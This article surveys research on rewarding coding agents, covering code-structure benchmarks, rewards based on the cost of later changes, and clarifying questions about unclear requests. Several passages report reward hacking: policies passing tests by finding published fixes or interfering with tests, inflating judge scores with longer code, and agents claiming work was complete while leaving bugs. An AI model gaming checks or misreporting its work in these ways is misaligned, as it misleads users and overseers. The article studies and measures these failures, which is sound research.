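OpenDesign has the same weakness as REAL's evaluation, because the screenshot and clicking agents that supplied the reward also grade the results. The screenshot rating rewards modern effects such as transparency and gradients, which a policy could add whether or not they suit the page. Xiao and colleagues compared OpenDesign's rankings with those of Design Arena, a site where people vote on web pages, and checked its ratings against human evaluators. Even if the agents generally agree with people, a trained policy could still exploit the cases where they don't. The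 models' improvement on PandasPlotBench, an existing benchmark for charts, is more independent evidence that the training helped.

The clicking agent makes this reward harder to exploit than one based on a screenshot alone, because a button that looks good but does nothing gets no credit when clicked. But neither agent grades how the code is organised, so a page that repeats the shop's brand colour in 40 places can score as high as one that defines it once.

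## Judging architecture by how well code takes later changes

Architectural quality shows mostly when requirements change. If a shop's web page sets its brand colour in 40 places, this causes no trouble until the shop picks a new colour and somebody has to make 40 edits. Analysers, reward models and rubrics are all used to predict from the finished code how such a change will go, but Themis is based on single-file commits, which leave out most of the evidence. A more direct approach is to request the change and see what happens.

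Three benchmarks from 2026 test coding agents this way. SlopCodeBench tracks how the structure of an agent's code changes from one request to the next. Needle in the Repo, the source of the copied addition functions, checks for particular design mistakes. Multi-step SWE tests whether the software still works after many hours of further requests.

### Agents extending their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent starts the first checkpoint with an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and the code it wrote before, but no record of the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The specifications describe only what a user of the program would see, such as its commands and output, so the agent has to choose the internal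 structure itself.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find text in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searching by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic through the first version has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth, while an agent that kept that logic behind one interface can add each new language there.

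Agents often squeeze new cases into a function that is already long. Orlanski and colleagues measure this habit as structural erosion. They first give each function $f$ a mass that combines its cyclomatic complexity, $CC$, with its number of lines, $SLOC$:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

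$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\, CC(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose a program has one function of 64 lines with a complexity of 16, and eight functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 2. The large function has a mass of $16 \times 8 = 128$. The small ones have a mass of 8 each, or 64 together. Erosion is therefore 128/192, or 0.67.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

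Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and compared their code with 473 open-source Python repositories, from which they sampled up to 30 commits each.

| Measure | Agents | Open-source repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Typical rise in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
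| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read the command-line options. By the end, the agent had replaced the library with a hand-written loop that had a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

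The levels are easier to compare than the rates, because a checkpoint and a sampled commit represent different amounts of work. The verbosity patterns also came partly from habits people noticed in agents' code, which makes them more likely to match that code. Some repetition is deliberate. Hugging Face's transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the agents' code, because its developers keep a separate implementation for each family of models.

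Orlanski and colleagues gave three GPT models a prompt that lists habits to avoid, such as needless checks, deep nesting and oversized functions. The code was cleaner with the prompt but still deteriorated about as fast from one checkpoint to the next, except with GPT-5.4, where it improved. With GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, a better result than Kadam got from a general instruction to write high-quality code, though the two studies used different measures. But with the prompt, GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at only 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%.

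One line in the prompt may have contributed to the decline. From the second checkpoint on, it told the agent to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages restructuring. A different prompt, which told the agent to plan first and refactor at the end, didn't stop the decline.

### Does erosion make the next change harder?

Without special prompting, GPT-5.5 had the best result of any model, at 14.8%, and no agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem. Orlanski and colleagues' figures give little support for the idea that the code's worsening structure caused this increase.

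| Measure of the current code | Correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate | Correlation with its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicted whether the next change would succeed, and the number of lines predicted the cost of that change much better than erosion did. A longer program costs more to change partly because the agent has more to read, so even the correlation between length and cost may have little to do with design.

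A reward for low erosion would therefore rely on another static metric with a weak link to its purpose. It would also be easy to exploit. A policy could split a function with a complexity of 12 in half at an arbitrary point, which would remove all of the function's mass from the numerator.

### Small projects with a tempting shortcut

Zhu and colleagues look for particular mistakes instead. Each of their 21 C++ projects contains a request with a sound solution and a plausible shortcut. On their project page, they sort the cases into six groups of "maintainability pressures". The table gives the share of successful attempts for each group, with two figures where the paper counts the parts of a group separately.

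| Pressure | What a good change does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Change locality | Stays in one place instead of spreading through the code | 48% |
| Reuse and repository awareness | Uses code that the project already has | 32% |
| Responsibility decomposition | Keeps different jobs in different components | 15% |
| Extension structure and dependency control | Adds behaviour without special cases or needless links between modules | 41% and 4% |
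| Testability and side-effect isolation | Keeps the clock, randomness and logging out of the core logic | 45% and 48% |
| State ownership and lifecycle | Gives data that changes a clear owner | 59% |

The paper also has a ninth dimension, interface design, with a success rate of 26%. Each figure comes from only two or three cases.

A case about reuse shows how the method works. The project can already filter records, and one module checks that every filter is valid. The agent has to add a short way to type a filter:

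```
status=open, priority=3
```

A sound solution splits this text into its parts and passes them to the existing module. The shortcut adds a second parser with its own check that the priority is a number. Both solutions accept the same filters today. But if the project later allows priorities such as "urgent", a developer working with the shortcut has to change the rule in two places. If they miss the second parser, the short form will reject valid filters until somebody notices.

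The request doesn't mention reuse. After the ordinary tests run, a hidden check searches for signs of a second parser, such as a call to `std::stoi`, a C++ function that turns text into a whole number. None of the 23 model configurations passed this case.

If the check were used as a reward, a policy could evade it by calling a different conversion function and keeping the second parser. Zhu and colleagues present such searches only as clues that make sense within one case. A follow-up request to allow "urgent" would reveal the duplicated rule no matter which function the policy called.

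In 11 of the 21 cases, the agent gets several requests in a row and has to build on its earlier answers. In the addition case, for example, the first tests cover only whole numbers, so a separate function for each type causes no trouble yet, and the agent tends to continue the pattern in later steps. Across all configurations, 54% of attempts at single-request cases succeeded, compared with 21% of attempts at cases with several requests. The two sets of cases also test different design problems, so the extra steps may not explain the whole gap.

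The best configurations, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 running as agents, solved 12 of the 21 cases. On average, agents solved 45%, and models without an agent's tools for exploring the project solved 28%. Every configuration failed the same five cases, four of which involve several requests.

### Many hours on one codebase

Requests in the first two benchmarks are small, but *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives agents two to four hours for each request. Its 69 tasks have 5 to 15 steps each, 574 in total, and cover nine programming languages. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for Lua 5.1, a small programming language, and then upgrades it version by version to Lua 5.5. Lua 5.3 introduced whole numbers as a separate type, which changes the results of some calculations. This upgrade is probably easier if the agent put all the arithmetic in one module than if it spread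 the arithmetic through the interpreter.

Every step starts from the code the agent left behind. Any behaviour the new version doesn't change must keep working, and most of the graders retest it.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of nine current models, passing 56.8% of the individual steps, but it passed every step of a task in only 18.5% of its attempts. Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not completed by any model. Averaged over all models, the share of attempts that had passed every step so far fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of a task to 9.0% in the last fifth. The share of steps passed regardless of earlier results fell more slowly, from 40.7% to 27.8%.

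Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Poor early design could produce this pattern, but so could other causes. A model is likely to fail several steps in a row on a hard task, and an unrepaired bug can cause failures at every later step that tests the old behaviour, however well the rest of the code is organised. Agents often didn't know they were leaving bugs behind. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem.

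Zeng and colleagues mostly grade the software's external behavior, so a tangled program that works gets full marks. To separate the effect of the inherited code from the difficulty of the step, they would also have to run the same step from a correct starting point, a comparison they list as future work.

### Bad structure or inherited bugs?

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for smaller tasks, using 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. The same agent made the second and third change of each sequence twice, with the same tests. One run started from the code that the project's developers had written for the earlier changes, and the other from the agent's own code. Five coding systems and two models produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

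| What counts as success | Difference when starting from the agent's own code |
|---|---|
| The new change works | −5.6 points |
| The new change works and all earlier tests still pass | −14.0 points |
| The new change works, counting only starting code that passed all earlier tests and hadn't already solved the task | +2.7 points (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1) |

Agents did worse on their own code, but the disadvantage disappeared when that code had no failing tests. Two-thirds of the starting points that agents had built already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of the changes made on top of them ended with every test passing. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents did worse mainly because they inherited bugs, rather than because the code was hard to work with.

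This result is evidence against the idea that agents' poorly structured code already makes work harder for other agents, but it comes from conditions in which structure matters least. Half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, the typical developer's change touched 17 lines in one file, and no sequence had more than three changes. A tangled module could still become hard to change in a large system or after its tenth change. The study also measures difficulty for agents, and people might struggle with code that an agent can change easily.

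A reward based on whether later changes succeed would therefore mostly teach a model to leave fewer bugs, at least on projects like these. To learn about design from that reward, one would have to compare only first versions that pass all their tests, which a gate would ensure.

### From later changes to a reward

*MaintainBench*, a benchmark in *MaintainCoder* (2025), already provides most of what this approach needs. One model writes a program, and a second model, such as GPT-4o-mini, makes four kinds of change to it. The second model is the same for every program, so differences in the results should come from the original code. The benchmark records how often the changed programs work, how many lines changed, and how much of the original structure remains.

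A trainer could use such results to reward the first version. Let $c_0$ be the cost of writing it and $c_k$ the cost of the $k$-th later change, measured for example in computing time, with a large fixed cost for a change that fails. If the first version passes its tests, its reward after $n$ changes is

$$r = -\left(c_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k\right)$$

and a version that fails its tests gets a reward lower than any of these.

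Suppose design A takes 10 units of work to write and 6 for each later change, while design B takes 14 to write and 2 for each change.

| Later changes | Total cost of A | Total cost of B | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | A |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | Tie |
| 2 | 22 | 18 | B |
| 3 | 28 | 20 | B |
| 5 | 40 | 24 | B |

A reward based only on the work up to delivery favors A, although B takes less total work from the second change on. If a GRPO group contains two programs of each kind, this reward gives each A program an advantage of 1 and each B program an advantage of −1. If the reward also counts the work on two or more later changes, the signs are reversed.

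Current rewards for coding agents judge the code only at delivery. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, uses the usual all-or-nothing test reward. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a more detailed reward, which gives partial credit for each requirement but nothing if the agent breaks behaviour it had to preserve. This protects existing behaviour, but A and B would still earn the same reward.

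No published training experiment appears to have based its reward on whether later changes succeed or how much work they take. Masud and colleagues found that rewards for code generation have functional correctness in common. Kadam's review lists the signals used in 628 studies, which include tests, analysers, people and reward models, but not later changes.

### Why nobody may have tried it yet

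The reward comes only after the later changes have been attempted, and it gives little information about which decisions led to it. A first version contains hundreds of decisions, and GRPO reinforces or discourages all of them together. If three later changes go well, the policy becomes more likely to repeat the interface that made them easy, and also the odd variable names in the same program. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper about rewards for coding agents, lists credit assignment among the open problems for agents that build whole repositories.

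Chance weakens the signal further. If later changes succeed 60% of the time on one program and 50% on another, it would take about 200 attempts on each to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Training doesn't need that much certainty about every pair of programs, but it would need many tasks.

Those tasks take a lot of compute. The Rufus-Air run used only about 4,000 of the available coding-agent tasks, in part because every reward required a separate sandbox and a session of tens to hundreds of actions. Testing eight first versions with three later changes each would add 24 sessions per task. Agents in Multi-step SWE spent a median of 45 minutes on each later step. At that rate, the added sessions would take 18 hours of agent time per task, or 72,000 hours for 4,000 tasks. Problems like SlopCodeBench's would take much less time. GPT-5.5 needed about 6 minutes per checkpoint, so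 a trial with 200 tasks, as many as Robeyns and Aitchison used, would take around 480 hours.

A reward model that predicts the cost of later changes would make most of these sessions unnecessary. But code length was the best predictor of cost in Orlanski and colleagues' comparison, so the model might mainly learn to score short programs higher.

Training can also favor the wrong design if it includes more later changes than real projects get. Design B costs 4 more at the start and saves 4 with each change, so it is cheaper only if projects average more than one such change. Suppose one project in five gets four changes and the others get none. The average is then 0.8 changes, and A costs 14.8 per project while B costs 15.6. A policy trained with three changes to every program would learn to write B everywhere and would waste money on the four in five projects that get no changes.

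Developers call this mistake speculative generality, which means building in flexibility for changes that never come. The three classes for a single tax rate were an example. Flexibility also helps only with the kind of change it anticipates. An interface for adding programming languages is useful in SlopCodeBench's search tool because two of the later checkpoints add languages, but it would have been useless if they had added output formats instead. A policy trained on such problems could learn to add that kind of interface whether or not a project needs it.

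Taking the changes from real project histories, as Pan and colleagues did, would give a more realistic mixture. But they accepted only projects with at least 50 commits and some activity in the past year, which excludes scripts that somebody wrote once and never changed. A training set would need such scripts too, so that the policy learns when A is the better choice. The later requests would also have to stay hidden from the policy, which could otherwise implement them in the first version.

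Finally, the changes must be neither too easy nor too hard for the agent that makes them. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on both designs, a reward for success will be the same for both. Pan and colleagues' result suggests that current agents may already be good enough that differences in structure don't show up in the results on small projects, and fewer differences would show up with better agents.

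Measuring the effort a later change takes, instead of whether it succeeds, would bring back some of the differences between designs, but the choice of measure matters. Counting changed lines, for instance, would lower the first version's score if a later agent cleaned up the code. A weaker agent would struggle more with bad structure, but training would then favour code that suits that agent. Neither approach shows how hard the code would be for a person to change, so researchers would still need developers to make some of the changes by hand and compare their effort with the reward.

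## Acting on unclear requests

A reward can only measure a program against what somebody wrote down, such as tests, a rubric or a later request. If the original request left out part of what the user wanted, even well-built code can be wrong. For example, a script that removes duplicate customer records may be tidy, secure and easy to extend but still delete the wrong ones.

*The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, treats unclear requests as the central problem of training coding models. People rarely state everything they want, and often notice what they left out only when a result gets it wrong. The team therefore regards every reward as a stand-in for the user's intent. As a model gets better at raising the reward, it also gets better at exploiting the difference between the reward and that intent.

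### Three demands and four rewards

The Qwen team wants a reward to have three properties:

- Scalability: it is cheap enough to produce for the huge number of programs in a training run.
- Faithfulness: it reflects what the user wants and not just a narrow part of it.
- Robustness: it stays accurate on unusual programs and while a model is training against it.

A reward should be practical to run on every program, capture what the user intended, and be hard to fool, but most rewards do only two of these. Tests take little compute and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover little of the user's intent. A language model acting as a judge can cover more of it, but a strong policy learns to fool the judge. Human experts capture the user's intent and are hard to fool, but they can't grade every program in a training run.

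The team tried a different reward for each of four kinds of work. It used tests for changes to existing repositories, a rubric judge for web pages, user feedback for everyday development, and an inspecting agent for projects written from scratch.

### Is the task clear, and do the tests match it?

The team builds its repository tasks from GitHub pull requests. An automated pipeline separates each fix from its tests, restores the old code, and checks that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. This shows that the tests can detect the original fix, but not that a reader could tell from the description what to fix.

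The paper gives four examples of faulty tasks. One task's description reads only "do-while loop", but its tests also check an operator the description doesn't mention. Another description refers the reader to a private Slack channel. A third describes a package that fails to load when an optional library is missing, but its tests check unrelated physics calculations. In the fourth, a test requires the program's output to contain a spelling mistake. A policy can solve the last two tasks properly and still fail, so training on them would penalise good work.

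To find such tasks, the team built a judge that explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests. It rates how clear the description is on a four-point scale, and decides whether the tests match the description or are stricter or looser. The table compares several versions of the judge with human annotators. Precision is the share of tasks the judge approved that the annotators also approved, and recall is the share of the annotators' approved tasks that the judge kept. (The paper doesn't define the terms, but this is the natural reading for a filter.)

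| Version of the judge | Clear description: precision / recall (%) | Matching tests: precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, majority of 3 votes | 97.3 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 78.7 |
| Qwen-Max, majority of 5 votes | 97.2 / 89.6 | 72.7 / 85.1 |
| Qwen-Max, majority of 3 votes | 95.5 / 92.2 | 73.5 / 76.6 |
| The same, with worked examples | 100.0 / 85.7 | 78.7 / 78.7 |
| The same, with examples and the original fix | 100.0 / 83.1 | 75.9 / 87.2 |

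The judge was good at recognising clear descriptions. Checking the tests was harder, because the judge had to work out from the code what the tests cover. Even in the best versions, more than a fifth of the tasks it approved had tests that didn't match the description, so a filtered training set would still contain many unreliable rewards.

The percentages are consistent with a set of only 77 clear tasks and 47 tasks with matching tests, so the versions differ by just a few tasks. The last version has the best overall balance on matching tests. For training, though, the version without the original fix may be safer because it approved slightly fewer bad tasks. A bad task gives misleading rewards every time the policy attempts it, which is worse than wrongly discarding one good task.

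The team then trained a Qwen-Turbo model with and without the filter. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The paper presents these results only as training curves, without final figures or margins of error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Tasks that a model never solved in repeated attempts were far more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. A trainer who concentrated on the unsolved tasks, assuming they were simply the hardest, would be selecting for faulty ones.

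Filtering out unclear requests makes the rewards more reliable, but it doesn't teach a model how to handle them. A model that sees only clear requests in training could even learn to treat every request as complete.

### Passing by shortcut

A policy can also pass suitable tests without solving the task, for example by finding the published fix or interfering with the tests. The Qwen team added a monitor that read each session's record and lowered the reward when it detected such a shortcut. Another agent periodically searched recent sessions for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list.

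The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the other two.

| Attempts | Without the monitor (%) | With the monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed using a detected shortcut | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed in total | 68.79 | 61.09 |

The model trained without the monitor has a higher total, but over 40% of its passes came from shortcuts. The monitor that supplied the penalty also counted the shortcuts, so the 60.53% may include some that it missed. The regular updates reduce this risk, but an independent check would have been stronger evidence.

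### Web pages, users and whole projects

For web pages, a language model scored screenshots and source code against checklists that averaged 26 items. Its scores ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, but matched people's judgments in only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties may explain some of the disagreement, but the low agreement matters because GRPO depends on individual comparisons.

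When the team trained against judges of this kind, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge that graded a recording of a browser clicking through the page avoided this problem and led to better pages. Xiao and colleagues' clicking agent used the same idea.

The user feedback came from 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company worked with a coding assistant. A language model labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative. "No, revert it" counts as negative, as does repeating a request in different words. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. About a fifth of the negative replies concerned misunderstandings.

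Training made work that users had approved more probable and work they had rejected less probable. On Aone-bench, a private benchmark, the resulting model scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for a baseline model trained to imitate all the sessions regardless of feedback. On the public SWE-bench Verified, it beat the baseline by 5.6 percentage points. Outsiders can't check the private result. Because the baseline had also learned to imitate rejected work, the comparison measures the value of the feedback labels, not the improvement over the original model.

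This feedback mostly arrives after the model has acted. It can discourage misreading requests, but it gives little guidance on when to ask for clarification. If a user simply answers a clarifying question, the labelling model would probably mark the reply as neutral, so the question would earn no credit.

For projects written from scratch, an evaluating agent turns the specification into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. Early versions often read the code without running it, fixed bugs before grading, or excused failed tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four projects in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%, but adding still more rules lowered this to 59.6%.

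The team also used the evaluator to select training data. A model trained on 9,139 approved projects scored 23.5, while one trained on the same number of randomly chosen projects scored 21.6. Training on all 19,050 available projects gave 24.8, so the selection mainly saved training time.

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward keeps working as models improve, and that trainers have to keep rebuilding their rewards. It leaves for future work how to reward a proper repair more than a superficial workaround that also passes the tests.

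### Why a test reward favours guessing

None of the Qwen team's four rewards is given directly for asking a good question. In an ordinary training environment with tests, nobody is there to answer, so a policy that stops to ask gets a reward of 0. If it guesses instead, its average reward is $p$, the probability that its interpretation is right. Guessing therefore gets more reward on average than asking, even when the interpretation has only a 1% chance of being right.

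Suppose instead that the right result earns 1, the wrong result earns −1, and a question that settles the matter costs 0.2. The average rewards are

$$\text{act: } p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1, \qquad \text{ask: } 1 - 0.2 = 0.8$$

Asking earns more on average than acting when $2p - 1 < 0.8$, that is, when $p$ is below 0.9. If the policy assigns a 70% probability to a shared email address making two customers duplicates, acting earns 0.4 on average and asking earns 0.8.

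More generally, if a wrong result earns $-L$ and a question costs $c$, asking pays when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{1 + L}$$

The table gives this threshold for several values.

| Reward for a wrong result | Question costs 0.05 | Question costs 0.2 | Question costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.975 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| −9 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The last row might suit a script that permanently deletes records, where even a 3% chance of a mistake justifies asking a question despite the 0.2 penalty.

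The calculation assumes that the user knows the answer. If a question resolves the ambiguity only with probability $s$, and otherwise the policy has to guess anyway, the threshold in the original example becomes $1 - 0.2/(2s)$. With $s$ at 0.5, asking gives a higher expected reward only when the policy's chance of guessing right is below 0.8. The policy also needs an accurate estimate of that chance, and an overconfident one will guess too often whatever the penalty for asking.

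### How often agents ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice missing information. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out details. It also played the user, with access to the full issue. In that role it could tell the agent which files needed changes, but had to say so when it lacked information.

When the researchers required agents to ask questions, every model solved more of the shortened issues, with a relative improvement of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

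Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. In a second experiment, each agent received either the full or the shortened issue. Each cell below gives the percentage of shortened issues on which the agent failed to ask, then the percentage of full issues on which it asked needlessly.

| Model | Told that it may ask | Told that asking is critical |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 / 8 | 18 / 3 |
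| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 / 0 | 10 / 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 / 46 | 6 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed far fewer gaps but asked more needless questions, and only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. The shortened issues leave out more than real users usually do, including code snippets and error messages, so missing details should be harder to notice in real requests.

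These models are now old, but newer ones seem to have the same problem. *CONTRA* (2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.5 and other newer models, and reports that methods letting the model decide when to ask often miss necessary questions. An alternative, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs for the same request and asks a question when they behave differently, but *CONTRA* reports that it asks many unnecessary questions.

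### Training agents to ask

GRPO can only reinforce clarifying questions that the policy asks, so training has to start from a model that sometimes asks them. It also needs a person or model to answer them. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5-Nano to simulate users with different preferences, such as wanting all the questions at the start. The policy, Seed-OSS-36B, had to find which functions in a repository needed changes, working mostly from vague requests.

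The reward was the sum of task success, a score for respecting the user's preferences, and a score for questions. The question score depended on the effort of answering:

- If the user could answer every question from the original detailed request, the session earned a bonus of 0.05.
- Each question that the user couldn't answer cost 0.1.
- Each question that required extra work, such as reading the code, cost 0.5.

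The results below are for vague requests. The first column combines how many of the right functions the model found with how many of its suggestions were right.

| Model | Finding the functions (0 to 100) | Low-effort sessions (%) | Preferences respected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
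| Trained on all three scores | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Penalizing bad questions hardly affected task success, but it made the sessions much easier for the user. Without the penalty, the model increasingly asked questions that the user couldn't answer or had to research. Rewarding results alone can therefore teach a model to guess when nobody answers its questions, or to ask too many when it can get answers without a penalty.

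The fully trained model asked at least one question on every vague request, up from half before training, and still asked questions on few of the precise ones. When requests were vague, it completely repaired about 36% of 100 issues, up from 29%, but its success rate on the original, detailed issues fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents. The participants rated the trained model 3.75 overall, against 3.45 for the original and 3.79 for GPT-5, which solved more tasks. In 79% of sessions, they thought the trained model asked about the right number of questions. But some complained that there were too many questions or that the questions were generic, and that an agent went in circles when they didn't have the details. The simulated users had apparently underestimated how much effort some questions take to answer.

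Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a separate model to write questions before a coding agent starts. Rewarding it for the agent's eventual success would have required a full coding session for every set of questions. Instead, a language model scored each set on four properties, and the reward was their average:

- The request doesn't already contain the answers.
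- The questions are specific to the issue and don't repeat one another.
- The user can answer them.
- They concern the kind of information that helps most, such as error messages.

The properties were scored in this order, and a set of questions that failed any check got no reward, so the model couldn't compensate for redundant questions by making them easy to answer.

On 250 shortened issues, the agent solved 22.4% without questions, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5 and 36.8% with questions from the trained model, which has 8 billion parameters. With the full issues, it solved 41.6%. The agent solved only three more issues with the trained model's questions than with GPT-5's, but the trained model asked fewer questions, an average of 3.0 compared with 5.1.

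Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm, but their figures don't fully support this. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and an earlier version of the model, with a share of 38%, solved just 24.2% of the issues. That version asked half as many questions, so the number and content of the questions must matter too. Every test issue also had something missing, so the experiment mostly measured how well the model chose what to ask and hardly tested whether it could tell when no question was needed.

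*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, tests both. Its tasks contain gaps and contradictions that an agent discovers only while working. The score combines precision $P$, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall $R$, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks ten questions and covers all four gaps has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.57. An agent that asks two questions, both useful, scores 0.67. Scale AI reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score improved its questions and its task success, and that the gains carried over between software repairs and database queries.

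### What should a question cost?

Ask-F1 treats all questions and gaps alike, but a user may care far more about one gap than another. A developer could account for this with the ask-or-act formula by estimating how much time a question takes and how much more time a wrong result takes than a right one. The formula's threshold depends on the ratio of the two. If a question takes two minutes to answer and a wrong guess takes 20 minutes to undo, the ratio is 0.1 and asking is worthwhile below 90% confidence. If the agent runs overnight, a question that stops all work until morning takes much more time. The agent could lose less time by continuing with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

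In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly have the agent weigh the expected benefit of asking each question against the user's effort in answering it. Their method matched or beat hand-tuned thresholds in four areas, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, but they didn't test it on programming.

Other researchers have tried to define which questions are a nuisance. *LHAW* (2026) flags repeated questions, questions that the request already answers, and sets of three or more that improve the result too little to justify their number. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget for interruptions and deducts more from it for questions that are hard to read or of little use. A question with a value of 10 out of 10 has no extra deduction for being avoidable, while one with a value of 2 has an extra deduction of 0.8. Requests for confirmation also count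 against the budget, so an agent can't avoid the deduction by presenting a guess for approval.

### Should the agent work it out instead?

FrontierCode, a benchmark built by Lu and colleagues, takes nearly the opposite approach to unclear requests. They argue that other benchmarks give agents too much guidance, and they keep their task descriptions about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. The agent has to infer what the maintainer wants from the same context a human contributor would have.

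There is a good case for having agents look for answers in the code before asking the user. If a shop's code already treats the email address as a customer's identity, an agent that asks what counts as a duplicate wastes the user's time. Stronger models also seem to need less help finding their way around a repository. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of issues when it had asked which files to change and 38% when it hadn't, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% and 61%. These rates come from different issues, so the comparison is rough.

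But a human contributor can also ask the maintainer, and Lu and colleagues don't describe any way for an agent to do so. Some information, like the requirements in the private Slack channel, isn't in the repository. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, even leading models that had to decide when to ask achieved only a fraction of the performance they had with full information. One common cause was that they were confident in a wrong belief.

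Exploring the code and asking the user also work well together. The Claude Sonnet models in *Ambig-SWE* usually searched the repository first and asked only about what they couldn't find. This took about four questions per issue, compared with six for Qwen 3 Coder. In the calculation, searching raises $p$, and the agent asks if $p$ is still too low.

Design decisions often depend on information that the agent can't find by searching. The code can't show whether the shop will add a second payment provider next month, but the owner may know. By asking, the agent could learn whether to build a flexible interface or a single plain function. A reward based only on today's tests would give the agent no credit for asking, because both designs pass, but a reward that also counted the effort of later changes could.
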